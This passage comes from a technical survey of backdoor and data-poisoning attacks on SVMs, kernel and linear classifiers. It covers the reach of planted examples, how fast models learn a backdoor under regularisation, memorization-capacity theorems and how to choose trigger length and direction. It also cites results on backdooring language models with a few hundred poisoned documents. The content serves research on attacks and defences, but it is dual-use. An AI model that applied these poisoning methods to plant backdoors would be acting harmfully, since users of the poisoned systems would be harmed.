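Gosch and colleagues found that changing C had little effect on accuracy but could strongly affect robustness to poisoning. This fits the formulas, since ordinary examples have many neighbours with the same label and need only small coefficients, while a mislabelled example often needs a larger one. The evidence is indirect because their kernels came from neural networks for graphs and their attacker changed features but not labels.

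### How far one planted message reaches

So far, the triggered input has been a copy of the message that the attacker planted. In practice, the attacker wants to send new spam. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, give an exact formula for the effect of one planted example on any input, for kernel regression without regularisation. The change in an input's score is

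(planted example's label − its score in the clean model) × R

where R compares the input with the planted example after removing everything that the clean training data can already reproduce. If the input is the planted example itself, R = 1.

For an RBF kernel and an orthogonal trigger, the formula becomes much simpler. Suppose the planted example is a triggered copy of a training message x, and the clean model scores x at −1. A new spam message x′ has the score f(x′) in the clean model. The removed parts cancel, R becomes K(x, x′), and the poisoned model gives the triggered version of x′ the score

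b f(x′) + (1 + b) K(x, x′)

Clean inputs have R = 0, so their scores do not change. Similarly, a backdoor in an unused direction does not change a linear model's predictions on clean inputs, but the RBF result requires zero regularisation.

If the clean model scores the new message at −1, the trigger works when K(x, x′) is above b/(1 + b). The next table gives this threshold as a distance when the trigger is a white 3×3 square. The first three values of γ are in the range Cinà and colleagues used for MNIST.

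| γ | Similarity b | One planted image affects others within a distance of | Minimum squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.996 | 37 | 445 |
| 0.005 | 0.956 | 12 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.638 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

For comparison, two images are 10 apart if they differ only in 100 pixels that are black in one and white in the other. With a small γ, one planted image can therefore affect very different digits, but the model needs a huge norm to fit it, and regularisation prevents that. With a large γ, the model fits the planted image easily, but the bump reaches almost no new images. The attacker then has to plant many samples, spread out so that each new triggered input has one nearby.

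As γ grows, the distance in the third column approaches 3, the length of the trigger. The new triggered image is then closer to the planted image than to its own untriggered version, as in nearest-neighbour classification. *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (2020) argues that SVMs behave much like nearest-neighbour classifiers when the kernel is narrower than the spacing between training points and the offset is negligible.

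With a narrow kernel, the offset often matters because all the other terms in a new input's score are close to zero. *Behavioral analysis of support vector machine classifier with Gaussian kernel* (2020) gives an example with 200 training samples in one class and 100 in the other. A narrow kernel classified every training sample correctly, but all the test samples it got wrong came from the smaller class. As the kernel narrows, if C is large enough, the offset approaches the difference between the class sizes divided by the total, here 1/3. In that limit, the model assigns a new triggered input to the larger class, regardless of what the attacker planted.

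Hayase and Oh also tested the reach of a local kernel. They used the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance rather than with squared distance. Their toy dataset had two long parallel rows of points, one for each class, and the trigger shifted a point by 1 in a third direction. A single planted point flipped only one triggered test point, and its influence was negligible more than 10 steps along the row.

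On photographs of trucks and deer, ten planted images optimised against the same Laplace kernel gave an attack success rate of only 11%, even on the training images. With a kernel derived from a neural network, which gives distant points more influence, one planted image was enough for 100%. The optimisation started from random images, so a better starting point might have improved the result for the Laplace kernel.

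An RBF kernel is also flat at its peak. Granziol shows that if a planted cluster dominates the score at a triggered input, the squared gradient there is 4γ²r² times the squared shift in the score, where r is the distance from the input to the cluster. Very close to the planted samples, the trigger can therefore have its full effect even though small changes to the input barely affect the score.

### Linear and polynomial kernels

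With a linear kernel and a trigger t orthogonal to the inputs, a triggered input and a clean input have the same similarity as their originals, x·x′. Two triggered inputs have a similarity of x·x′ + ‖t‖². The extra term doesn't depend on the original inputs, so one trigger can't swap two classes here.

With a polynomial kernel, (x·x′ + R)ᵈ, where R is a constant, the trigger's effect on the score can depend on the input. For d = 2, the score f(x) is a quadratic function of the input x, so the change caused by the trigger t, f(x + t) − f(x), is a linear function of x. The same trigger can then raise the score of spam and lower that of legitimate mail, if a linear function can separate the two. In general, the change is a polynomial of degree d − 1.

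The RBF kernel has no such limit. For an orthogonal trigger t, it can represent a model in which f(x + t) = −f(x) for every clean input x, so one trigger swaps the two classes. Without an offset, this model's squared norm is 2/(1 − b) times that of the clean model, or 4 times when b = 0.5. It is less clear whether trained RBF SVMs learn such swaps well. Cinà and colleagues used a separate trigger for each class on their RBF SVMs too, so they didn't test this.

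When γ is very small, an RBF SVM loses most of this flexibility. The kernel is then roughly 1 − γ‖x − x′‖², and the constraint that the two classes have equal total coefficients cancels every term except 2γx·x′. An RBF SVM with constant C therefore behaves like a linear SVM with constant 2γC. For example, γ = 0.0005 and C = 100 give the equivalent of a linear SVM with C = 0.1, which is fairly strongly regularised. Cinà and colleagues observed that their RBF SVMs with a small γ had to increase their norm to learn the backdoor, as the linear models did.

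The kernels also respond differently if the attacker makes the trigger stronger at test time. If a model scores a message at −1 and its triggered copy at +1, doubling the trigger raises the copy's score to +3 when the model is linear. In the RBF worked example with almost no regularisation, doubling it gives a score of 2.4 when b = 0.9, but only 0.88 when b = 0.5 and 0.11 when b = 0.1. At ten times the trigger's original length, even the score for b = 0.9 falls to about 0.002, because the input is far from both the planted message and the clean one.

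## Model complexity and the speed of backdoor learning

The kernel formulas predict that a large λ or a small γ makes a triggered copy of an image hard to fit. The main experimental test on SVMs is *Backdoor Learning Curves*, which Cinà and colleagues released in 2021, revised in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. They trained linear and RBF SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers at many settings, and measured how quickly each model learned a backdoor as the poisoned samples gained influence.

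### The learning curve and its slope

To control that influence, Cinà and colleagues multiply the loss on the poisoned samples by a number β between 0 and 1. The trained weights w minimise

L(D, w) + β L(P, w) + λΩ(w)

where D is the clean training data, P the poisoned samples and Ω the penalty on the weights. At β = 0 the poison has no effect, and at β = 1 a poisoned sample counts as much as a clean one. For an SVM they take Ω = ½‖w‖², so λ = 1/C in this section.

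The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test samples, measured against the attacker's labels, as β rises. If the curve drops early, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned samples have little weight in training.

Its slope at β = 0 can be calculated without training on the poison at all. At the minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero, and it has to stay zero as β changes:

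∇L(D, w) + β∇L(P, w) + λ∇Ω(w) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to β shows how the weights move:

dw/dβ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(P, w)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. By the chain rule, the loss on the triggered test samples T then changes at the rate

dL(T, w)/dβ = −∇L(T, w) · H⁻¹ ∇L(P, w)

A negative rate means that the model is learning the backdoor. This happens when the weight change that fits the poisoned samples also fits the triggered test samples. A larger λ makes H larger, so the weights move less.

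This expression for the slope is a sum of influence functions, one for each pair of a poisoned sample and a triggered test sample. Each influence function estimates how the loss on the test sample would change if the poisoned sample counted slightly more in training. The derivation requires a smooth loss. Hinge loss has a corner, so for an SVM the formula holds only while no training example reaches or leaves the margin. The same condition applies to the 2012 attack on SVMs.

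The raw slope can be any number, so Cinà and colleagues rescale it to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0)

A θ near 1 means fast learning, and a θ near 0 means almost none.

In the earlier example of m bare triggers of length r in an unused direction, a linear SVM without an offset has a loss of 1 − βmr²/λ on the same trigger at test time, until the loss reaches zero. The slope, −mr²/λ, is steeper with more poison, a larger trigger or weaker regularisation. The table gives a worked example with mr² = 1.

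| λ | Slope at β = 0 | θ | Loss at β = 1 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 0.94 | 0 (from β = 0.1) | 1 |

A low slope doesn't prove that the attack fails. In the first row, the loss has barely moved, but the score is already positive, so the model puts the bare trigger in the target class. A strongly regularised model keeps all its scores close to zero and learns everything slowly, including the clean task. In one plot for an RBF SVM with λ = 100, all the losses lie roughly between 0.8 and 1.1, close to the hinge loss of 1 that a model would have if it scored every image at 0. Cinà and colleagues plot the attack success rate next to the slope.

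They suggest using the slope to choose hyperparameters faster, since computing it doesn't require retraining each candidate model on poisoned data. But the defender would have to guess the trigger and would need clean data to train the starting model.

### The experiments

Each task has two classes, with 1,500 training and 500 test images. The table shows what varied between datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

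| Dataset | Class pairs | Input to the classifier | Trigger, with the stronger version | Range of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7/1, 3/0, 5/2 | Pixels from 0 to 1 | 3×3 patch (6×6) | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | airplane/frog, bird/dog, airplane/truck | AlexNet features | 8×8 patch (16×16) | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Imagenette | tench/truck, cassette player/church, tench/parachute | AlexNet features | Pattern over the whole image, intensity 10 (75) | 0.00001 to 0.001 |

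The patches have random patterns and are in the lower right corner of the image. The larger CIFAR-10 patch covers a quarter of the image, whereas the Imagenette pattern at intensity 10 is almost invisible. Cinà and colleagues plotted the learning curves at poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, and used 10% elsewhere. They tried ten values of λ for each linear model, and combined ten values of λ with five of γ for the RBF SVM.

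### What speeds up learning

Weaker regularisation, more poison and a larger or more visible trigger all made the loss on triggered samples fall faster. A larger γ in the RBF SVM had the same effect, although λ mattered more. In sufficiently flexible models, the loss on clean test images hardly changed even at 20% poisoning. The other class pairs gave similar results.

These factors also interact. In weakly regularised models, a small amount of poison was enough for fast learning, and enlarging the trigger helped the attacker most. Granziol's theorem about identical poisoned samples may explain why the amount of poison matters less in these models. With an RBF kernel, the shift is proportional to m/(c + m), where m is the number of poisoned samples and c is the weight of the penalty relative to the summed loss. Increasing m from 15 to 150 raises this fraction only from 0.94 to 0.99 when the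 penalty is weak (c = 1), but from 0.13 to 0.60 when it is stronger (c = 100).

Cinà and colleagues enlarged the trigger both in the training data and at test time, so their finding about trigger size needs qualifying. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the test trigger fixed and strengthened only the training trigger. For logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes, attack success rose to a peak and then declined as the training trigger got stronger.

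### Accurate models that resist the trigger

Cinà and colleagues put most emphasis on a range of settings where a model classifies clean images accurately but the trigger mostly fails. They found it by plotting clean accuracy and attack success against the slope θ, with one point for each setting. At the lowest slopes, attack success dropped while clean accuracy stayed high. They also retrained the RBF SVM on poisoned CIFAR-10 and Imagenette data across the grid of λ and γ, and found the same range at large λ and small γ. Fewer settings resisted the attack when the trigger was larger or more visible.

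A worked example shows how such a range can exist for linear models. Suppose the two classes have averages −μ and +μ, the model has no offset, and the trigger t has length r and is perpendicular to μ. When λ is very large, all scores are close to zero and every training example pulls on the weights equally hard, whichever of the three losses the model uses. The weights are then proportional to the average of yᵢxᵢ. If a share p of the training set consists of triggered images from the −1 class with the label +1, that average is

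(1 − 2p)μ + pt

On clean inputs, this model simply checks which class average is nearer. That is enough for high accuracy if the classes are easy to tell apart. A triggered image that is otherwise average for the −1 class gets a score proportional to

pr² − (1 − 2p)‖μ‖²

so the backdoor fails on it unless the trigger is long enough. The table gives the minimum length as a multiple of the distance between the two class averages.

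| Poisoning rate | Minimum trigger length |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.87 |

If the averages of two digits were 5 apart, for example, 10% poisoning would require a trigger of length 7.1. A white 6×6 square in a black corner has length 6, so it would fail on the average image, but an 8×8 square would work. The condition no longer depends on λ, so even stronger regularisation would not stop the larger square. This matches the shrinking range in the experiments and resembles the RBF case, where the backdoor works at any λ.

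The choice of tasks probably helped the strongly regularised models stay accurate. Cinà and colleagues picked the MNIST pairs on which their models had the highest clean accuracy, and a model that has to separate harder classes may lose too much accuracy if it is regularised as strongly. They plot the results for classical models without a table of values, so it is difficult to say exactly how much accuracy the models lose at the resistant settings.

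Linear models are also not resistant to backdoors by default. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with all ten digits, every linear model learned a backdoor triggered by a white 3×3 square at a poisoning rate of 5%.

### A contradiction about the safe settings

In one sentence, both the 2022 and 2024 versions of the paper describe the linear models that resist backdoors as "low-regularized classifiers", which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

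The sentence is almost certainly a mistake. In the next one, Cinà and colleagues write that strong regularisation and a small γ "also constrain" the RBF SVM, which makes sense only if the linear models were constrained too. The resistant models in the plots have the lowest slopes, and a few paragraphs later they attribute low slopes to strong regularisation. Their learning curves are also flatter at larger λ, as expected from the formula for the slope. In the conclusion, they advise regularising as strongly as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable.

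The values of λ are less clear. The paper gives the range for linear models as 0.0001 to 100, or 0.00001 to 100 on Imagenette, but the learning curves include values of 10,000 and 100,000. If the stated ranges are for C, λ = 1/C runs up to 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Imagenette. This covers every value listed for the linear models' curves except one, for a ridge classifier on CIFAR-10. Neither reading fits all the values for the RBF SVM.

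The same confusion between λ and C appears in a smaller experiment. Cinà and colleagues used influence functions to find the seven training images that most affected the classification of a randomly chosen test image. For flexible SVMs, many of the seven carried the trigger, and for constrained SVMs they did not. But the MNIST caption gives λ = 0.01 for the flexible model and 0.001 for the constrained one, which is backwards if λ = 1/C. Reading the numbers as C makes the captions agree with the text. The experiment is only an illustration, since it used one test image per dataset for each type of model.

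These errors do not change the direction of the main finding, but anyone reproducing a particular setting should take it from the published code.

### Do models have to grow to learn a backdoor?

Cinà and colleagues explain the resistant range by saying that a model has to become more complex to learn the backdoor, and that regularisation prevents this. To test the explanation, they tracked two numbers as β increased. One is the length of the weight vector,

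ρ = ‖w(β)‖

and the other measures how far it has turned from its clean direction:

ν = ½(1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between w(0) and w(β). ν is 0 if the direction has not changed, 0.5 if the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

As the linear models learned the backdoor, ρ generally rose, except on the MNIST pair 5 and 2, where the clean model already had large weights. A bare trigger in an unused direction always increases ρ, because it adds a perpendicular component to the clean weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If the clean weights and the added component both have length 2, ρ rises to 2.83 and ν to 0.15.

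Mislabelled images are different because they also weaken the clean weights. In the strongly regularised example above, with ‖μ‖ = 1, a trigger t of length 3 and 10% poisoning, adding the poison changes the weights from 0.9μ to 0.8μ + 0.1t, in the same units. Their length falls from 0.9 to 0.85, but the average triggered image now has a positive score. Linear models can therefore learn a backdoor without the length of their weights growing, although such growth is common in the experiments.

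RBF SVMs with a large γ and a small λ learned the backdoor without a larger norm, unlike those with a small γ. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so a model that fits its training data already needs a separate bump for almost every image. At γ = 0.05, two images at distance 10 have a similarity of only 0.007. If all the images were this isolated, fitting 150 poisoned images as well as 1,500 clean ones would lengthen the weight vector by only about 5%.

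### Regularisation as a defence

Regularisation has a practical advantage as a defence because it only requires changing a setting. Cinà and colleagues cite Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument that regularisation is the only defence suited to deployed machine-learning systems, because the others require expensive changes to the training pipeline.

However, a value of λ that is safe for one dataset may not be safe for another. Doubling every feature has the same effect on a linear model as dividing λ by four, and if the loss is summed over the training examples, a larger training set also weakens the regularization from a fixed λ. The defender would have to find the safe range again for each task.

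The attacker in these experiments also did not adapt to the model's regularisation. The revised version of Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues' single-sample paper, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), assumes an attacker who knows C and lengthens the planted point to compensate. In an unused direction, the required length is 1/√C, or √λ in this notation. At λ = 100, the attacker needs just over 100 fully white pixels that are black in every clean image. Strong regularisation makes such an attack more conspicuous but doesn't rule it out.

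Some evidence suggests that regularisation can also help the attacker. Granziol and Flynn analysed ridge regression on random data with random labels, where an added trigger marks the poisoned samples. As λ rises, the model's weight along the trigger falls, but the attack success rate doesn't always fall with it. More regularisation tended to make the attack more successful when about 1% of the data was poisoned and the ratio of features to training examples was about 0.013, which they take as typical of MNIST. They observed the same tendency in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. In the ridge model, the share of poisoned data had a much larger effect than λ on the weight along the trigger.

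A formula from Flynn and colleagues helps to reconcile this with the SVM experiments. For two classes with normally distributed features, the attack success rate of a linear model is

Φ((shift − margin) / spread)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the shift is how far the trigger raises the score, the margin is how far below zero the model scores the average clean image of the attacked class, and the spread is the standard deviation of the scores. Regularisation reduces all three, so its effect on the attack depends on which falls fastest.

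In ridge regression with uncorrelated features and an averaged loss, the penalty multiplies the weight along each direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of the training data in that direction. Low-variance directions therefore lose the most weight. In Granziol and Flynn's data, every direction has variance 1 before poisoning, and the triggered samples add more along the trigger. If they add 0.25 and λ = 1, the weights in other directions fall to 50% of their unregularised values, but the trigger's weight falls only to 56%. The labels are also random, so the model has no real margin for the trigger to overcome, and the attack benefits when the spread of the model's scores on clean inputs shrinks. If the clean data didn't vary along the trigger, the variance there would be only 0.25, and the trigger's weight would fall to 20%.

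By this calculation, regularisation works best against a faint trigger placed where clean images hardly vary, if the clean classes differ along directions with much higher variance. A patch in the black corner of an MNIST image fits that description, but a trigger spread over varied photographs may not. Neither Granziol and Flynn nor Flynn and colleagues repeated the SVM experiments, so this explanation still needs a direct test on the models that Cinà and colleagues trained.

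Another option is to penalise how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. Granziol shows that for linear regression this is equivalent to increasing λ, while for an RBF kernel it acts like reducing γ. He also proves that, in kernel ridge regression, a stronger penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely. This is compatible with the small loss of accuracy that Cinà and colleagues report on test data, because a model can fit its training data less closely without making more mistakes on new images.

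## Memorization capacity and when a backdoor can exist

Regularisation affects which classifier training selects, but training can select a backdoored classifier only if the model class contains one. Manoj and Blum determine whether it does using a quantity they call memorization capacity. Their theorems apply to any kind of two-class model, but only under strict assumptions.

### The assumptions

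1. Some classifier h* in the model class labels every clean input correctly. For a linear spam filter, this means that a flat boundary separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly.
2. The trigger leaves the true label unchanged. If h* is linear with weights w*, an added trigger is safe when it is perpendicular to w*, or when it is shorter than the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input.
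3. The learner returns a classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set. It has no penalty on large weights and no preference between classifiers that make equally few mistakes.
4. The attacker draws m random examples from outside the target class, adds the trigger and relabels them. Some classifier in the model class must then fit the clean and poisoned examples together without a single mistake.

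Each class must also make up at least 2% of the clean data. The attack succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model assigns the target label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new triggered inputs. This must hold for any number of clean examples.

### Counting the regions a model can relabel

Memorization capacity measures how freely a model class can label regions outside the clean data, where triggered inputs lie, while still labelling the clean data correctly. With two possible labels, the capacity is at least 1 if the class can give one such region either label without changing its labels on the clean data. A capacity of 2 requires two such regions that the class can label in all four combinations.

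Formally, the capacity is the largest k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ, the model class contains a classifier h such that

h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[h(x) = h*(x)] = 1 on clean data

Clean data therefore fall in these sets with probability zero. Only the sets that a permitted trigger produces from inputs outside the target class matter for a backdoor.

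The VC dimension, a more common measure of flexibility, is the size of the largest set of points that a model class can label in every possible way. Picking one point from each island gives such a set of size k, so the capacity can never exceed the VC dimension. Both equal d if all the clean data sit at the origin of a d-dimensional space and the model is a linear classifier without an offset. Usually the capacity is lower, because it measures only the flexibility that remains after the model has fitted the clean data.

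Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed a game in which the VC dimension matters directly. The attacker replaces the whole model instead of poisoning its data, and the trigger is a random clean input. The new model may disagree with the old one on at most a share ε of inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can recognise the trigger almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Unused directions don't matter in this game because the trigger is an ordinary input.

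### The two theorems

Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the memorization capacity is at least 1. If the capacity is at least k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once, each with its own target class.

They also state the converse, that no attack can meet all their conditions if the capacity is 0. Their argument uses the set of all triggered inputs from outside the target class. If clean data land in this set with positive probability, the backdoor makes the model misclassify some of them, which a large clean training set would prevent. If clean data never land there, a backdoored classifier and h* agree on the clean data but give the set opposite labels. The model class can then label the set either way, so its capacity is at least 1.

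### Why the number of poisoned samples can stay fixed

The poisoned samples are random draws from the triggered inputs. VC theory guarantees that with enough of them, any classifier that fits them all will also give the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs. Clean examples rule out some of these classifiers but don't weaken the guarantee for the rest. The required number is of the order of

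(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

which doesn't depend on the size of the clean set. As the clean set grows, the poisoning rate can fall towards zero.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also treats planting a backdoor as an ordinary learning problem. The standard guarantee in the paper multiplies the VC dimension by log(1/ε), a factor that Manoj and Blum leave out. For example, a linear filter with 57 features and an offset has a VC dimension of 58. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and the unspecified constants set to 1, Kaneko's version gives about 3,600 poisoned emails. That is 26% of the training set if there are 10,000 clean emails, but 0.04% if there are 10 million.

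The one-sample attack by Peinemann and colleagues needs far fewer poisoned samples than the VC guarantee because it only has to work on the small weights that SVM training tends to produce. The guarantee has to cover every classifier that fits the training data, including the one least useful to the attacker.

In experiments on language models, the number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on more clean data. An attack with 100 documents failed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when these made up 49% of the data. VC theory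 doesn't explain why the same number was enough for small and large models, since its bound generally rises with the number of parameters.

### Three model classes

Suppose the clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. A linear classifier then has d − s unused directions v₁, v₂, and so on, all perpendicular to the data and to each other. If the attacker uses a trigger of length ηᵢ along each vᵢ, with target label tᵢ, the weights

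w = w* + 2M Σᵢ tᵢvᵢ/ηᵢ

store all the triggers, where M is the largest clean score in absolute value. Clean inputs keep their scores, while trigger i changes the score by 2M in the direction of its target, which is enough to overrule any clean score. The capacity is therefore at least d − s. If 100 pixels are black in every possible clean image, for example, a linear classifier can store 100 single-pixel triggers. An unused direction can also involve several features. If one column of a table is always the sum of two others, the attacker can use a total that doesn't add up.

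In the second example, the clean data fill a convex body, such as a ball or a cube, so every small region inside it has some chance of containing clean data. The model is a linear classifier without an offset, and Manoj and Blum exclude points that lie exactly on the true boundary. Tilting the boundary even slightly changes the predicted labels in a wedge that contains clean data, so any classifier other than h* makes mistakes. The memorization capacity is therefore 0, although the VC dimension is d.

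The proof of the zero-capacity theorem has a gap when the excluded points are put back. For a counterexample, suppose h* counts a score of exactly zero as spam, and the trigger turns every spam message into the same point p on the true boundary, away from the origin. A finite clean training set almost certainly has no points on the boundary, so a small enough tilt gives p a positive score without mislabelling any training example. The attack therefore succeeds with any number of clean examples. The capacity is still 0, because every tilted classifier would mislabel some clean inputs outside the training set. The proof does not account for this difference between fitting each finite training set and being right on all clean data. Few real attackers could hit the boundary exactly, but the theorem needs an extra condition to rule out such cases.

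The third example has a single feature, with clean data spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true labels change sign s times, and the model can change sign up to d times. Relabelling one point within a stretch of constant sign takes two extra sign changes, one on each side of the point, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. For instance, a decision tree with eight leaves can change sign seven times, so it can memorise three points if the true labels change sign once.

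The capacity can therefore be positive even when clean data fill the whole space. But the trigger must then move every attacked input to one of a few exact values. Adding 0.1 to each input would instead produce a range of values that also contains clean inputs.

### A random direction is often enough

An attacker who doesn't know which directions are unused can pick a direction at random. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions has a component of length about √(s/d) inside any fixed s-dimensional subspace. If s is much smaller than d, nearly all of the vector lies in unused directions. The remaining component can't change the true label if it is shorter than the margin γ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input.

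Manoj and Blum prove that this works with probability at least 1 − δ when d is at least on the order of s log(s/δ)/γ². *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) lowers this requirement to the order of (s + log(1/δ))/γ². With s = 20, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and constants set to 1, the required number of dimensions falls from about 610 to 98.

Unlike in the one-sample attack, which also uses a random direction, the attacker still has to plant as many samples as VC theory requires.

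### Relaxing the assumptions

A soft-margin SVM or a ridge classifier doesn't minimise the number of training mistakes, so the fixed sample count is no longer guaranteed. Whether it still holds can depend on how the software defines its loss. In the earlier kernel ridge example, with a similarity of b = 0.9 between the clean message and its triggered copy, five planted copies are enough for any number of clean copies if the loss is a sum over training examples and λ = 1. If the loss is an average and λ = 0.01, the attacker needs about 4.7 planted copies for every 100 clean ones, so the number grows with the dataset.

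If 5% of clean emails have the wrong label, a linear filter usually can't fit them all, so the attack fails under a definition that requires zero training error. But the filter can still learn a trigger in an unused direction. This leaves every clean score unchanged, so a learner that minimises the total number of mistakes will make none on the poisoned emails.

Noise in the attacker's own labels is more of an obstacle. When a random share q of labels is wrong, the standard bound that Kaneko cites grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². This suggests that the attacker needs 1.6 times as many samples if a moderator corrects 10% of the poisoned labels, and 25 times as many if the moderator corrects 40%.

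The zero-capacity theorem also does not rule out backdoors that slightly reduce clean accuracy. For example, an email might have two features. The first is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the email is spam when this feature is negative. The second is within 0.0001 of zero in 99.9% of clean emails and spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the rest. The trigger sets the second feature to 1. Clean data fill the square, so a linear classifier without an offset has capacity 0. Yet a classifier that labels an email as spam when the sum of the two features is negative lets all triggered spam through and gets 99.97% of clean emails right.

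This classifier makes fewer training mistakes than the true rule once there are about three poisoned emails for every 10,000 clean ones. The number of poisoned emails needed now grows with the clean set, but the poisoning rate is still only about 0.03%.

Memorization capacity does not account for the size of the weights. A trigger of length 4 needs a weight of at least 0.5 to raise a score from −1 to +1, while a trigger of length 0.01 needs a weight of at least 200. Both count equally towards the capacity, but a regularised model is unlikely to learn the shorter trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that a suitable limit on the weights prevents a linear classifier from fitting the poisoned data if the trigger is no longer than the margin.

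### What this suggests for RBF kernels

Manoj and Blum don't analyse RBF kernels, but their closest result covers classifiers that take the sign of a weighted sum of finitely many fixed features. The attack works if the trigger gives a nonzero value, always with the same sign, to a feature that is zero on all clean data, and doesn't change the features that are nonzero on clean data. Polynomial kernels on pixel values fit this description. For example, lighting up a pixel that is black in every clean image makes the square of its value positive but doesn't change the products of other pixels.

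An RBF kernel has infinitely many features, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the rest of this paragraph is inference. An RBF classifier can fit any labels on any finite set of distinct points, so its VC dimension is infinite and the VC formula gives no finite number of poisoned samples.

RBF kernels can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. If there are gaps between the two clean classes, between clean and triggered inputs, and between inputs with different triggers, then for every γ some RBF classifier labels every clean input correctly and gives each trigger any label the attacker chooses, so the capacity is unlimited. If clean data surround the triggered inputs instead, the backdoor will usually reduce clean accuracy, because the score is continuous and a positive score at one point makes the scores just around it positive too.

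The capacity therefore can't explain why the RBF SVMs in Cinà and colleagues' experiments resisted triggers at small γ and large λ. The norm is more informative, because for a white 3×3 square, the minimum squared norm calculated earlier falls from 445 at γ = 0.0005 to 5.5 at γ = 0.05.

For linear classifiers with limited weights, Manoj and Blum use a bound that depends on the norm instead of the number of dimensions. Applied to an RBF kernel, it gives a sample count on the order of (squared norm + log(1/δ))/ε². With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and constants set to 1, the minimum norms above correspond to about 180,000 poisoned images at the smaller γ and 4,000 at the larger. Both are far above the 150 poisoned images in a typical run of those experiments, so the bound is too loose to predict how many an attacker needs. The bound is higher at the smaller γ, which is consistent with the experiments,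 where a smaller γ made the backdoor harder to learn.

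## How strong a trigger should be and in which direction

An attacker has to choose a trigger's length and direction, but memorization capacity does not account for length. The two main theories reach different but compatible conclusions about length because they cover different cases. Wang, Xian and colleagues, in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, lengthen the trigger in training and at test time together, and conclude that longer triggers make better attacks. Flynn and colleagues lengthen only the training trigger, and prove that attack success peaks at a certain length and then falls.

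### Overlap between clean and triggered data

Wang and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1. The attacker picks each training example with probability p, adds the same trigger to it and labels it 0, whatever its true class. The learner's risk here is the average squared difference between its estimate and the correct value, which is the true probability for clean inputs and 0 for triggered inputs.

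A model trained on this data is fitted to a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. The best prediction is the same as before the attack where only clean inputs occur, and 0 where only triggered inputs occur. The attacker loses accuracy on clean or triggered inputs only where the two overlap, because the model must give both the same prediction there.

For a trigger of length r, let q be the share of clean inputs that are more than r/4 from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction. If the two classes have different shares, q is the larger one. Let R be the learner's risk on new examples from the poisoned mixture. Then

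clean risk ≤ (R + 2q) / (1 − p)

triggered risk ≤ (R + 2q) / p

R is the ordinary error from learning with limited data, and for many methods it goes to zero as the training set grows. A longer trigger reduces q, as does pointing the trigger in a direction where the clean data vary less, but more data does not.

At 5% poisoning, the second bound is 19 times the first. The proof also shows that, even with the best answers for the mixture, the average absolute error from overlap is exactly 19 times as large on triggered inputs as on clean ones. Overlap therefore ruins the attack long before it much reduces clean accuracy.

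There are also lower bounds. For squared error they have the form

clean risk ≥ c₁p²g² − c₂√R

triggered risk ≥ c₁(1 − p)²g² − c₂√R

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and g is the lowest density of class 1 in a small ball one trigger length from its average. If clean data are still common at that distance, no amount of training data brings both risks to zero.

*Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less quantitative version of this idea, based on an analysis of kernel models. It hypothesises that an effective attack barely changes predictions on clean points far from the poisoned data. This suits an RBF kernel, but in a linear model direction matters more than distance, and even a distant poisoned point can change many clean predictions if it lies along a direction in which the clean data vary.

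### The length needed for Gaussian data

Suppose the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the clean model's risk falls in proportion to n^(−γ) as the number of training examples n grows. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered inputs both fall at least as fast. To meet this definition, the trigger has to get longer as n grows so that clean and triggered inputs overlap less.

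The best direction for a trigger is provably the direction of least variance, and the trigger's squared length, r², must grow in proportion to ln n. If the variance in that direction is σ², the attack provably succeeds when r² is at least 32σ²γ ln n and fails when r² is below about 2σ²γ ln n.

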